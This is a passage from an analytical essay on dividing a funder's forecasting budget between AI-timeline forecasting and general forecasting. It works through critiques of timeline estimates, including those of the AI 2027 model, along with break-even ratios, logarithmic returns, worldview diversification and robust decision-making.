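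Abramovitch was mostly objecting to quick, pooled estimates, but the most influential forecasts may be of a different kind. *AI 2027*, for example, came from a small team that spent months on one scenario. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch said that his criticism covered *AI 2027* too. He expected its very aggressive predictions to turn out wrong and make people who work on AI safety look silly. Lifland shared Abramovitch's doubts about quick, pooled forecasts but was more excited about work like *AI 2027*. He was unsure how much his own annual survey of AI predictions had achieved, but decided to run it again in 2026, partly because it took only 18 hours of his time and perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's.

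People also seem to follow some forecasts more readily than others. Superforecasters have generally been much less worried about existential risk than most effective altruists, and a commenter under Tereick's 2024 announcement doubted that this had changed how the movement spent its money. Tereick replied to such doubts that the 2022 tournament had certainly changed some people's beliefs and, through those beliefs, some careers and grants. If the commenter is closer to the truth, funders have acted on forecasts that made AI look urgent and ignored forecasts that made it look less dangerous. In that case, some of the money credited to timeline forecasts would probably have gone to AI anyway.

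Even when a forecast changed how a funder spent money, the change may have been a mistake. In Cook's spending model, a forecaster who wrongly convinced a funder to plan for the short timeline instead of the medium one would lower the funder's score by about 26%. If we judged forecasters by how much money they moved, we would count this as a success.

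## Objections to letting timeline estimates steer funding

All the calculations so far assume that timeline estimates are good enough to use. Some critics would keep the estimates out of funding decisions altogether. Others object only to the common shortcut of planning as if one person's median were the date when transformative AI will arrive.

Rejecting a study's median date has different implications for funding than rejecting its method. People usually remember *Bio Anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, for its 2020 median of about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work at the time, summarised the study as giving more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the study's estimate for 2036 as 18%. A critic who thinks it foolish to plan around 2050 can still want a funder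 to prepare for that 18% chance, but one who thinks Cotra's method is worthless will want the funder to ignore both the median and the 18%.

### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a detailed case that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with similar past cases, a sound theory or a good track record.

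Probability estimates about AI lack the kind of evidence that supports estimates of car accidents or asteroid impacts. Car insurers have past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they also have a theory that lets them extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen and calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor evidence of whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise models that assume AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and this criticism applies to timeline studies like *Bio Anchors* too.

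Without cases or theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Track records can't easily show who estimates extinction risk accurately, because extinction may be very unlikely. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who propose this example, calculate that an organiser would need about 100 million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better.

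Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A better test would give both of them the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%. On the logarithmic rule, the better forecaster would then lead by about 0.0025 points a question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions needed is

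(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance. Someone could run that test. But it would still leave open whether skill at forecasting rare accidents carries over to extinction by AI.

Arrival dates are more promising to forecast, because a 15% chance is not tiny and forecasters can check their predictions about AI's progress every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of meaningful AI milestones. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question only required AI to do well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

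They also concede that risk forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A government that restricts the release of AI models has to justify the burden to the people who bear it, and "the forecasters said 3%" is a poor justification. A foundation dividing its own money doesn't owe the public the same explanation. But if it pays for forecasts that a government will use, it should also pay the forecasters to explain their reasoning.

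### What a budget implies

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. Lifland argues more pointedly that people who won't give a number still make decisions that imply one. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he uses the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols because AGI is too speculative to consider is acting as if it is far away, while someone who avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if it could be close.

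In the earlier choice between a quick project and a slow one, the slow project was better only if the chance of transformative AI arriving early was below one third. A foundation that funds the slow project is therefore betting that the chance is below one third, even if it refuses to discuss timelines.

However, the foundation's budget implies only a range of probabilities, because its choice is consistent with either 2% or 30%. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* adds that theories about ideally rational agents don't straightforwardly show that real people should assign explicit probabilities to their beliefs. A funder needs to know whether its probability is above or below one third, and it can often judge that without defending a precise figure.

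Some AI spending may not depend on the probability of AGI arriving soon passing a particular threshold. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one comment questioned whether current spending needs even a 10% chance of AGI in the fairly near future to justify it. Another pointed out that a threat from AI doesn't justify every project that claims to address it. A donor who supported both a lobbying group trying to pause AI and an organisation that later sped it up has probably made at least one mistake, regardless of when AGI arrives.

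Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the funder's estimate of how dangerous AI is. For projects that pay off soon, disagreement about the danger can matter far more than disagreement about the date. A funder that values AI forecasts in proportion to the risk of extinction will value them about eight times as highly if it uses the AI experts' 3% instead of the superforecasters' 0.38%. Switching from the slow curve to the fast one only reduces the value of a two-year general project from 98% of its original value to 87%.

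### The errors in the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's task-length trend. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal as saying that a model should have a strong conceptual basis or fit existing data well before anyone uses it to make decisions. Titotal thought this one did neither. Many curves fitted the past data and led to different dates.

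An invented example shows how much the shape of the curve can matter. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings in task length, and the next one will take four months. If every doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 26 months. After three doublings, or about a year, the two curves are only about five weeks apart, so a year of noisy measurements might not show which is right.

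The original model gave a 45% weight to an accelerating curve, and Lifland later thought the weight should have been higher. He argued that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, so its task length would have no limit. A curve whose doublings all take the same time can't reach that point in a finite time. His argument supports eventual acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence about when the acceleration starts, which a funder also needs to know.

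Some of titotal's criticisms were correct. A mistake in the team's code was the main reason the model fitted the past badly, and fixing it alone moved the median by about nine months. After the team dealt with all the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of its own, the median on Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

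The team called this normal for a young field, and corrections have also gone the other way. According to Kokotajlo, fixing an error in Tom Davidson's model of AI progress would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

A correction of that size can reverse a grant decision. Suppose a funder choosing between the quick and slow projects had counted a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 as early arrival. At a 55% chance of early arrival, the quick project is worth 7.3 units and the slow one 4.7. At 30%, they are worth 5.8 and 6.2. The funder would have chosen the wrong project because of errors in somebody else's model. It would have lost only 0.4 units, because the corrected figure was close to the threshold. If the true chance had been 5%, it would have lost 3.4 units.

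A reader who knew only the medians would have seen the forecast move past 2027. The full distribution still included a 30% chance of arrival by the end of that year, which is enough to justify preparing for it.

### Plans that survive extreme uncertainty

titotal declined to offer a rival model, because precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. The advice instead was to look for "plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty in how AI actually goes" and to avoid anything that would go badly wrong if the forecast failed.

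Lifland largely agrees, but he finds the advice hard to apply on its own. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which implies a 0.5% chance in the next five. It could also mean giving some weight to the expectations of people running AI companies, who often think AGI will come soon. Those two interpretations lead to very different plans, and he thinks a robust plan has to work if AGI comes early.

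Each of them is partly right. Suppose a third project is worth 6.5 units whether AI comes early or late. It has the highest expected value of the three if the chance of early arrival is between 25% and about 42%. It also has the best worst case, since the quick project could produce only 4 units and the slow one only 2. A funder that cares mainly about avoiding bad outcomes can therefore follow titotal's advice without any probability. But if the chance of early arrival is really 0.5%, the slow project is worth almost 8 units, and the funder gives up about 1.5 units for protection it hardly needs. The funder needs at least a rough probability to judge whether that sacrifice is reasonable.

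### When agreement is weak evidence

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to study it, so a funder who trusts early dates because many people who study AI believe them could be misled. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI within ten years. Half of them go to work on AI, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The field then has 100 people with short timelines and 80 with longer ones, so 56% of the field has short timelines, compared with 20% of the original group, though no one has learned anything new.

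Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something like this has happened with fears about AI among AI researchers and among forecasters, many of whom belong to the effective altruism movement. They also worry that forecasters copy one another. The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, and its published medians give participants in any similar contest an obvious starting point.

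Forecasts with early dates may also spread more easily. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter defended the title *AI 2027* by arguing that other titles would have attracted less attention. That is one reader's opinion, but a scenario named after Lifland's median at the time, 2031, would probably have had fewer readers.

Social pressure can favour late dates too. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned about superintelligence for many years, accused Open Philanthropy of sincerely reaching conclusions that suited its "funders and friends". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, he said that people lost status for expecting AGI soon until ChatGPT changed this, after which they could lose it for expecting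 AGI more than 30 years away. If he is right, some of the movement towards early dates since 2022 reflects fashion as well as evidence.

A standard formula shows how little a crowd adds when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, eight forecasters are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and 100 are worth about 1.7. Recruiting 92 more people from the same circle adds almost nothing.

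A small exercise from 2017 gives some idea of how similar timeline estimates can be within a close group. Toby Ord asked eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. He reported in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The medians spanned 55 years, so the group had no consensus, but five of the eight were within three years of each other. People who work together have usually discussed such questions already, so their estimates may not be independent even when they write them down separately.

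None of this shows that early dates are wrong. Outsiders have biases too, and they did worse on at least one important question. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had publicly predicted a billion-dollar run by 2025. A funder who dismissed her circle as a clique would have had a much worse forecast. It makes more sense to count the circle as one or two opinions and look for people who reached their dates in a different way.

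### Open Philanthropy's long timelines

Yudkowsky mainly objects that one funder's timeline determined how the field's money was spent. He says that as late as 2020, Open Philanthropy's position centred on Cotra's 30-year median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Staff had told him that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. He knew that some staff disagreed, but thought an organisation could tolerate dissent without letting dissenters direct any money. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

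He objects that the official date was too late, the opposite of the usual worry that timelines draw too much money to AI.

In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that 30 years and a 10% risk were a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020. But the researcher thought these beliefs had made little difference to technical grants, because people prefer to work on early-arrival scenarios, where they expect to have more influence. Another commenter with inside knowledge had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money was aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the official figures suggested. As evidence, the commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 was an important reason for giving AI such a high priority.

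Karnofsky also replied, accepting that his earlier forecasts might count as bad but not that they had led to bad decisions. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By December 2025 he gave AGI more than a 50% chance by about 2031. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time working out what the foundation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to spend more on alignment research and less on policy, and he thought that would have been worse.

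Yudkowsky had rejected the 10% defence in advance. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

The leverage calculation helps show what each side gets right. If effort achieves four times as much when AI comes early, a funder who puts the chance of early arrival at 10% should give that case about 31% of the weight, and one who puts it at 50% should give it 80%. So Karnofsky could give early arrival far more weight than its probability alone suggested, and Yudkowsky could still think that was much too little.

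The defence relies on the recollections of people who were judging their own work, or that of colleagues and funders. A count of how many past grants were meant for each scenario would be better evidence. Some details support Yudkowsky's broader concern. The researcher recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for the foundation's view on a question and getting no answer, because staff didn't want grantees to adapt their beliefs to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it shows that staff took the danger seriously. Another commenter said the foundation could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure partly for the signal it would send.

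It is also too early to say that the 30-year median was wrong. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year. Barnett's own median for that was around 2045. titotal noted that nobody can yet call the dates bad, because AGI hasn't arrived.

Yudkowsky said that he had given no date himself and had only told Cotra that nobody knew. A commenter replied that his public statements implied a median of about 2028 to 2030. Those statements included an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, though Yudkowsky had called the bet not very serious. Lifland's point about law school also applies here, to a critic of other people's timelines.

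An official date is dangerous whether it is too early or too late. Applicants who know that a foundation expects AGI in 2050 have a reason to propose 20-year projects, and those who know it expects AGI in 2029 have a reason to call everything urgent. Karnofsky's habit of asking about three, five and ten years is a partial remedy. A foundation that now expects AGI soon should spend as much time asking what it would regret if AGI were 30 years away as it spends on these shorter timelines.

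### Who gains from an early date

Most people in this argument have something at stake. MIRI wanted grants, and Karnofsky was defending his own record. AI companies can attract investors by predicting powerful AI soon. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that Anthropic officially predicted it for early 2027. A research group that forecasts early arrival can expect more attention and donations if funders believe it. People who sell general forecasts have the opposite interest.

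A stake in the answer can also make a forecaster more careful. According to another commenter there, advisers to Open Philanthropy earned unusually large returns by investing on the assumption that AI would progress faster than the market expected. They had a strong reason to get the forecast right before they invested, and afterwards they had a reason to want other people to agree with them.

A funder can allow for such interests without assuming that anyone is lying. Suppose a forecaster benefits when people expect transformative AI to arrive early. She predicts early arrival 90% of the time when it is coming, but also 60% of the time when it isn't. If the funder starts with a 30% probability of early arrival, her prediction that it is coming should raise that only to 39%. If she predicts late arrival, against her interest, the funder's probability of early arrival should fall to about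 10%.

If AI Futures Project gains from forecasting early dates, the later dates it published in 2025 would deserve more weight than the earlier ones it published in 2026, because they went against its interest. The group also published corrections that made its famous scenario look less likely, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding problems. That is good evidence of honesty, although a funder about to move millions of dollars could pay critics much more.

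The conflict of interest is hardest to manage when the people who produce the estimate also receive funding that depends on it. A foundation can reduce the conflict by agreeing on the fee before it sees the estimate, and by asking someone who won't be applying for AI grants to review the work.

### Whether publishing a date speeds up the race

If a respected forecaster says that AGI is three years away, a government may prepare for it. An AI company or a rival government may also decide that it has to build it first.

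Some evidence suggests that insiders took this danger seriously. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that other groups would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. This account does not show that publication would have had that effect.

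The case for publishing has somewhat firmer support. Another commenter argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and hold them to account if it doesn't happen. The titotal exchange shows the benefit of accountability, since the team learned of its bug because it had published the model and invited criticism. If the estimate had been secret, funders could have kept relying on it without knowing about the mistake.

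An early date can also damage the forecaster's credibility if it passes without the predicted event. Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. But one reader expected nobody to hold the title against the team if, by the end of 2027, AI had advanced so far that it no longer looked like a normal technology. Kokotajlo told Yudkowsky that the team would probably have changed the title if he had complained before publication. In hindsight, Kokotajlo thought *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better.

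Publishing an early date for transformative AI was probably more likely to speed up the race in 2018 than it is now. Few people then took short timelines seriously, so a credible early date might have been news to a company or a government. Today AI companies publish early dates themselves, so one more from a foundation is unlikely to change their plans. A foundation can reduce the remaining risk by publishing the whole distribution, including the late tail, along with its reasoning, and by keeping the most eye-catching year out of the title.

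## Setting the split and deciding when to revise it

A foundation can accept most of the objections to timelines and still have to divide its forecasting budget. The division depends on four quantities, and only the first two come mainly from a timeline:

- p is the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years, but late enough for people to act on a forecast first. The calculations below assume a lead time of 18 months.
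- s is the share of general forecasting's value that survives the risk of early arrival.
- L is the good that $100,000 of AI forecasting does if AI arrives in that period.
- G is the good that $100,000 of general forecasting does if AI never interrupts it.

Both L and G include the chance that somebody acts on the forecast, and L also includes any extra leverage in early-arrival scenarios. The next dollar should go to AI forecasting if pL is greater than sG, or equivalently, if the stakes ratio, L ÷ G, is greater than s ÷ p.

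### The break-even stakes ratio

On the fast curve, the chance that AI has not arrived is 81% after 18 months and 25% after ten years, so p, the difference, is 56%. A general project whose benefits come evenly over ten years keeps 54% of its value. The break-even stakes ratio is therefore 0.54 ÷ 0.56, or just under 1.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 56% | 35% | 16% |
| Break-even if general benefits come in years 0 to 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
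| Break-even if general benefits come in years 0 to 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Break-even if general benefits come in years 5 to 15 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

For the ten-year project, a funder should put the next dollar into AI forecasting if its stakes ratio is above six, and into general forecasting if the ratio is below about one, whichever of the three timeline curves it uses. Between those values, the choice depends on the curve. At a ratio of 3, for example, AI forecasting is the better choice on the fast and middle curves, but general forecasting is better on the slow one.

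A longer lead time strengthens the case for general forecasting. If the people who receive AI forecasts need three years to act, the break-even ratios for the ten-year project rise to 1.3, 2.9 and 6.9.

The stakes ratio is harder to estimate than p or s. In the invented example used to test Lifland's argument, the general project was worth 10 units, and the AI forecast was worth 3 or 20, depending on whether its chance of improving a decision was 0.3% or 2%. At the lower chance, the ratio is 0.3 and general forecasting is the better choice on every curve. At the higher chance, the ratio is 2 and AI forecasting is the better choice on the fast curve only. Those two guesses about whether anyone will use the forecast differ by a factor of nearly seven, more than the gap between the fast and slow break-even ratios. Colleagues who think they disagree about timelines may therefore disagree more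 about whether officials will use forecasts.

### What the comparison leaves out

In the comparison, AI forecasting has value only if transformative AI arrives between 18 months and ten years from now. This understates its value, because a forecast of how AI will affect jobs or computer security can help a government even if transformative AI is decades away. If AI forecasting does a tenth as much good when transformative AI has not arrived after ten years, the slow curve's break-even ratio falls from 5.6 to 3.7. The fast curve's ratio hardly changes.

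Assuming that a quantity is zero has misled better-funded analysts. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2007 debate in the American Congress over whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, varied 17 assumptions and found that the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any other level of compensation.

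General forecasts can also improve decisions about AI, as a forecast of a war over Taiwan might. If a general project improves those decisions a tenth as much as an AI project does, every break-even ratio rises by a ninth. The ratio for the slow curve, for example, rises from 5.6 to 6.2.

Some spending helps both sides of the split. Better methods for writing questions help people who forecast flu and people who forecast AI, and an experienced team can move between the two. A funder can pay for this shared work first and then divide what remains. Otherwise, the side whose budget covers it will look less cost-effective than it is.

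### Dividing a whole budget

The break-even ratio determines where the next dollar should go. If the funder used it to allocate the whole budget, one side would get everything, even after its best projects had been funded.

Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. Suppose a field has about as many problems at each level of difficulty, where each level is ten times as hard as the last, and the harder problems are no more valuable on average. Finishing each level then costs ten times as much as finishing the one before and produces about the same benefit. Benefits therefore rise with the logarithm of spending. If x is AI's share of the budget, the total value is

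pL × ln(x) + sG × ln(1 − x)

plus a constant. The best split is the one at which an extra dollar does equal good on either side, so pL ÷ x = sG ÷ (1 − x), which gives

x = pL ÷ (pL + sG)

| Stakes ratio | AI share, fast | AI share, middle | AI share, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 15% |
| 3 | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 64% |

A funder with a ratio of 10 should give AI the larger share on any of these curves, but the timeline determines whether general forecasting gets 9% or 36%.

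Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, and he warns that the law can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Forecasting may be near its beginning, with perhaps 30 full-time technical people. The formula also always gives each side something, because it treats the first dollar as infinitely valuable, but a 5% share too small to pay one person's salary may achieve nothing.

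Returns may also diminish less steeply. According to *Pareto Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns but used a flatter curve in 2021 for GiveWell. Such curves have a steepness η, which is 1 for logarithmic returns and was 0.375 for GiveWell. The best split satisfies

x ÷ (1 − x) = (pL ÷ sG)^(1/η)

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) offers a rough figure in between. He thought that once a cause already received tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much, which implies a steepness of about 0.7. At a stakes ratio of 3, the AI shares are:

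| Returns | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| Karnofsky's rough figure (η = 0.7) | 84% | 60% | 29% |
| GiveWell (η = 0.375) | 95% | 69% | 16% |

Timelines therefore matter most when a funder can keep finding projects nearly as good as the last. A funder may be able to do this with forecasts bought from AI systems, since the thousandth question costs no more than the first, but probably not with long research reports, because few people can write a good one.

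These shares apply to all funders' combined spending, not to each funder's own budget. Suppose other funders already spend $6 million on AI forecasting and $2 million on general forecasting, and a new funder has $2 million. With a stakes ratio of 3 and the middle curve, 57% of the $10 million total, or $5.7 million, should go to AI forecasting. Other funders already spend more than that, so the new funder should give all its money to general forecasting. With the fast curve, AI forecasting should get $7.6 million, so the new funder should give it $1.6 million.

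### Averaging the inputs

When a foundation's staff disagree about which curve is right, the simplest rule is to average the curves and maximise expected value on the result. With equal weights on the three curves, p is 36% and s is 74%. The break-even ratio is then 2.1, and AI gets 59% at a stakes ratio of 3.

Averaging works well for estimates of arrival dates, since they are probabilities of the same event and we will eventually learn whose were closer, but it works badly for the stakes ratio when people disagree about values. For example, one trustee might care mostly about the very long-term future and set the ratio at 100, while another cares about people alive today and sets it at 1. On the averaged timeline, the first would give AI 98% and the second 33%.

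If the foundation finds the two trustees equally credible, it might average their ratios, get 50.5, and give AI 96%. But it could just as well measure everything in units of one AI forecast. A general forecast is then worth 0.01 to the first trustee and 1 to the second, so the average is 0.505 and AI gets 49%. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit.

Open Philanthropy illustrated this problem in 2018 with an example about chickens. If a funder measures value in human lives and sees at least a 10% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, animal charities probably get a great deal of the money. If the funder measures value in chicken lives instead, a 10% chance that humans count for astronomically more has almost the same effect as certainty, so the funder favors human charities.

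### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Open Philanthropy chose not to use a single unit. Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, and proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview he found highly plausible. He thought this made sense when there was high uncertainty between the worldviews and steeply diminishing returns to funding any one of them.

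In Karnofsky's example, one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money equally produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Giving it all to the best worldview produces 10, because ten times the money does only twice as much good. Concentrating the money would do more good only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He also favored spreading the money because people with different values might agree to share before they knew which of them would be rich, and because a foundation with staff in several causes can change direction faster.

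If the two trustees each get half the budget and ignore one another, AI receives the average of 98% and 33%, or 65%. But both budgets pay for work in the same fields. If each trustee looks at the total, the first will put everything into AI. The second wants AI to have a third of the money, and it already has half, so she will put everything into general forecasting, leaving AI with 50%. In this example, the split depends almost entirely on how credible the foundation finds each trustee. If it gave the first a weight of 70%, AI would get 70%.

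Coefficient Giving says it works roughly this way. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains that it generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. The funder, then named Open Philanthropy, called an even division blunt and unprincipled, and suggested that worldviews could also make deals to get money when each could use it best. The first trustee could make such a deal by borrowing from the second now, when a fast timeline would make money most useful to her, and repaying with interest if transformative AI has not arrived in five years.

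This rule is for large funders. Karnofsky did not recommend it even to someone giving $100,000 a year. A donor of that size can support whichever side the rest of the field has neglected.

### Testing a split against many cases

Robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and change the plan to deal with those failures. Lempert and colleagues recommend it for deep uncertainty, when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model connects actions to results.

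A small version needs only nine cases, the three curves combined with stakes ratios of 1, 3 and 10. We can measure a bad split by the money it wastes. A split wastes 20% of the budget if the best split for that case would have done as much good with 20% less. With logarithmic returns, the results are:

| AI share | Cases that waste over 20% | Waste in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 of 9 | 50% |
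| 54% | 2 of 9 | 28% |
| 59% | 2 of 9 | 34% |
| 80% | 3 of 9 | 62% |

A 54% share has the smallest worst-case waste. It performs poorly only when the slow curve is combined with a stakes ratio of 1, or the fast curve with a ratio of 10. If the funder is wrong about only the timeline or only the stakes ratio, the waste is about 15% or less.

RAND found a similar pattern when it tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 cases, and only when three conditions occurred together: a drier climate, less rain reaching underground reserves, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

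The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the cases. Adding a stakes ratio of 100 to the list moves the safest share from 54% to 61%. A funder that excludes this ratio as too unlikely is implicitly making a probability judgement.

With these inputs, averaging the timelines gives 59%, separate budgets give 50% to 65%, and the robust test gives 54%. The differences are small enough that a foundation with similar inputs could start at 55% and spend its time finding out whether anyone uses the forecasts. If its staff disagree about values as much as the two trustees do, it should settle their budgets first and average only the timelines.

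### What should move the split

Starting from the middle curve and a stakes ratio of 3, where AI gets 57%, different discoveries have very different effects:

| Discovery | New AI share |
|---|---|
| The median arrival date moves one year earlier | 59% |
| The median falls from 14 years away to 8 | 67% |
| Officials need three years to act, not 18 months | 51% |
| AI forecasts improve half as many decisions as expected | 40% |
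| AI forecasts improve twice as many decisions as expected | 73% |

A one-year change in the median timeline moves the split by less than two percentage points, while learning that AI forecasts change half as many decisions as assumed moves it by 17. Funders can follow published timelines for free, but they can learn how often forecasts change decisions only by interviewing the people who received the forecasts. A foundation should therefore put most of its review effort into those interviews.

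The passage of time is weak evidence by itself. If three years pass without transformative AI, a funder who began with equal weights on the three curves should lower AI's share from 59% to about 56%. A striking new result should not change the share much either. If the result is twice as likely on the fast curve as on the slow one, and 1.5 times as likely on the middle curve as on the slow one, AI's share rises from 59% to 63%.

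Other funders' decisions can matter more than changes in timeline estimates. If a large supporter of general forecasting leaves the field, the remaining funders may need to move money towards general forecasting even if their timelines have become shorter.

### How often to review, and how far to move

Under the adaptive version of its plan, the water agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and make a correction only if the gap had passed a threshold set in advance. Adding those checks, without changing the plan's first steps, cut the number of cases that missed the cost goal from about 120 to about 30.

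Five years between reviews is too long for AI, because on the fast curve there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives between one review and the next. A yearly review reduces that chance to 13%. The foundation can also agree in advance on a few events that would trigger an early review, such as an AI company replacing its whole coding staff with AI, or a government adopting an emergency plan that depends on AI forecasts.

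Each review should repeat the whole calculation. Open Philanthropy considered having every interested staff member fill in the important numbers separately, then comparing the answers and discussing the largest differences. A forecasting funder could use the same exercise to find out whether its staff disagree about p, s or the stakes ratio.

A sensible threshold for revising the split is ten percentage points. If the best share for AI is 67% and the funder leaves it at 57%, about 2% of the budget is wasted. Closing one programme and hiring for another could easily cost more. On the middle curve, the median arrival date would have to fall from 14 years away to about eight to reach that threshold by itself.

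A threshold also keeps the funder from reacting to forecast changes that soon reverse. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later through most of 2025 and earlier again by the spring of 2026. A foundation that adjusted its grants each time would have cut AI projects and then tried to rehire the people who had worked on them.

Budgets can stay steady through much larger changes in opinion. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to put about 10% of its money into a "straightforward charity" budget, mostly through GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell reports that its recommendations will probably receive a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026, although expected dates for AGI have moved much closer since 2018.

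### Short grants and long ones

Short grants make it easier to change direction. Suppose the funder commits only half its budget at the 54% split and learns which of the nine cases is true before it spends the rest. If the slow curve and a stakes ratio of 1 are correct, it can put the second half entirely into general forecasting, and AI forecasting gets 27% of the total budget. If the fast curve and a ratio of 10 are correct, it can put the second half into AI forecasting, which then gets 77%. The waste in the worst case falls from 28% of the budget to about 7%.

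That is the most the funder could hope for, since nobody will know the right timeline for certain halfway through a grant. Waiting could also make the second half too late to do any good if AI arrives first. But partial information still helps, and some may come soon. For example, a one-year grant for a forecasters' course would let the funder see the Forecasting Research Institute's new comparison with AI before paying for more.

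Short grants suit projects that produce something useful each year, such as weekly outbreak warnings or a scenario write-up. An expert panel needs longer funding because it takes years to build a track record, and good people may refuse a job that could end in twelve months. The funder can commit to the full period but agree on conditions for stopping early, with several months' paid notice for staff if that happens.

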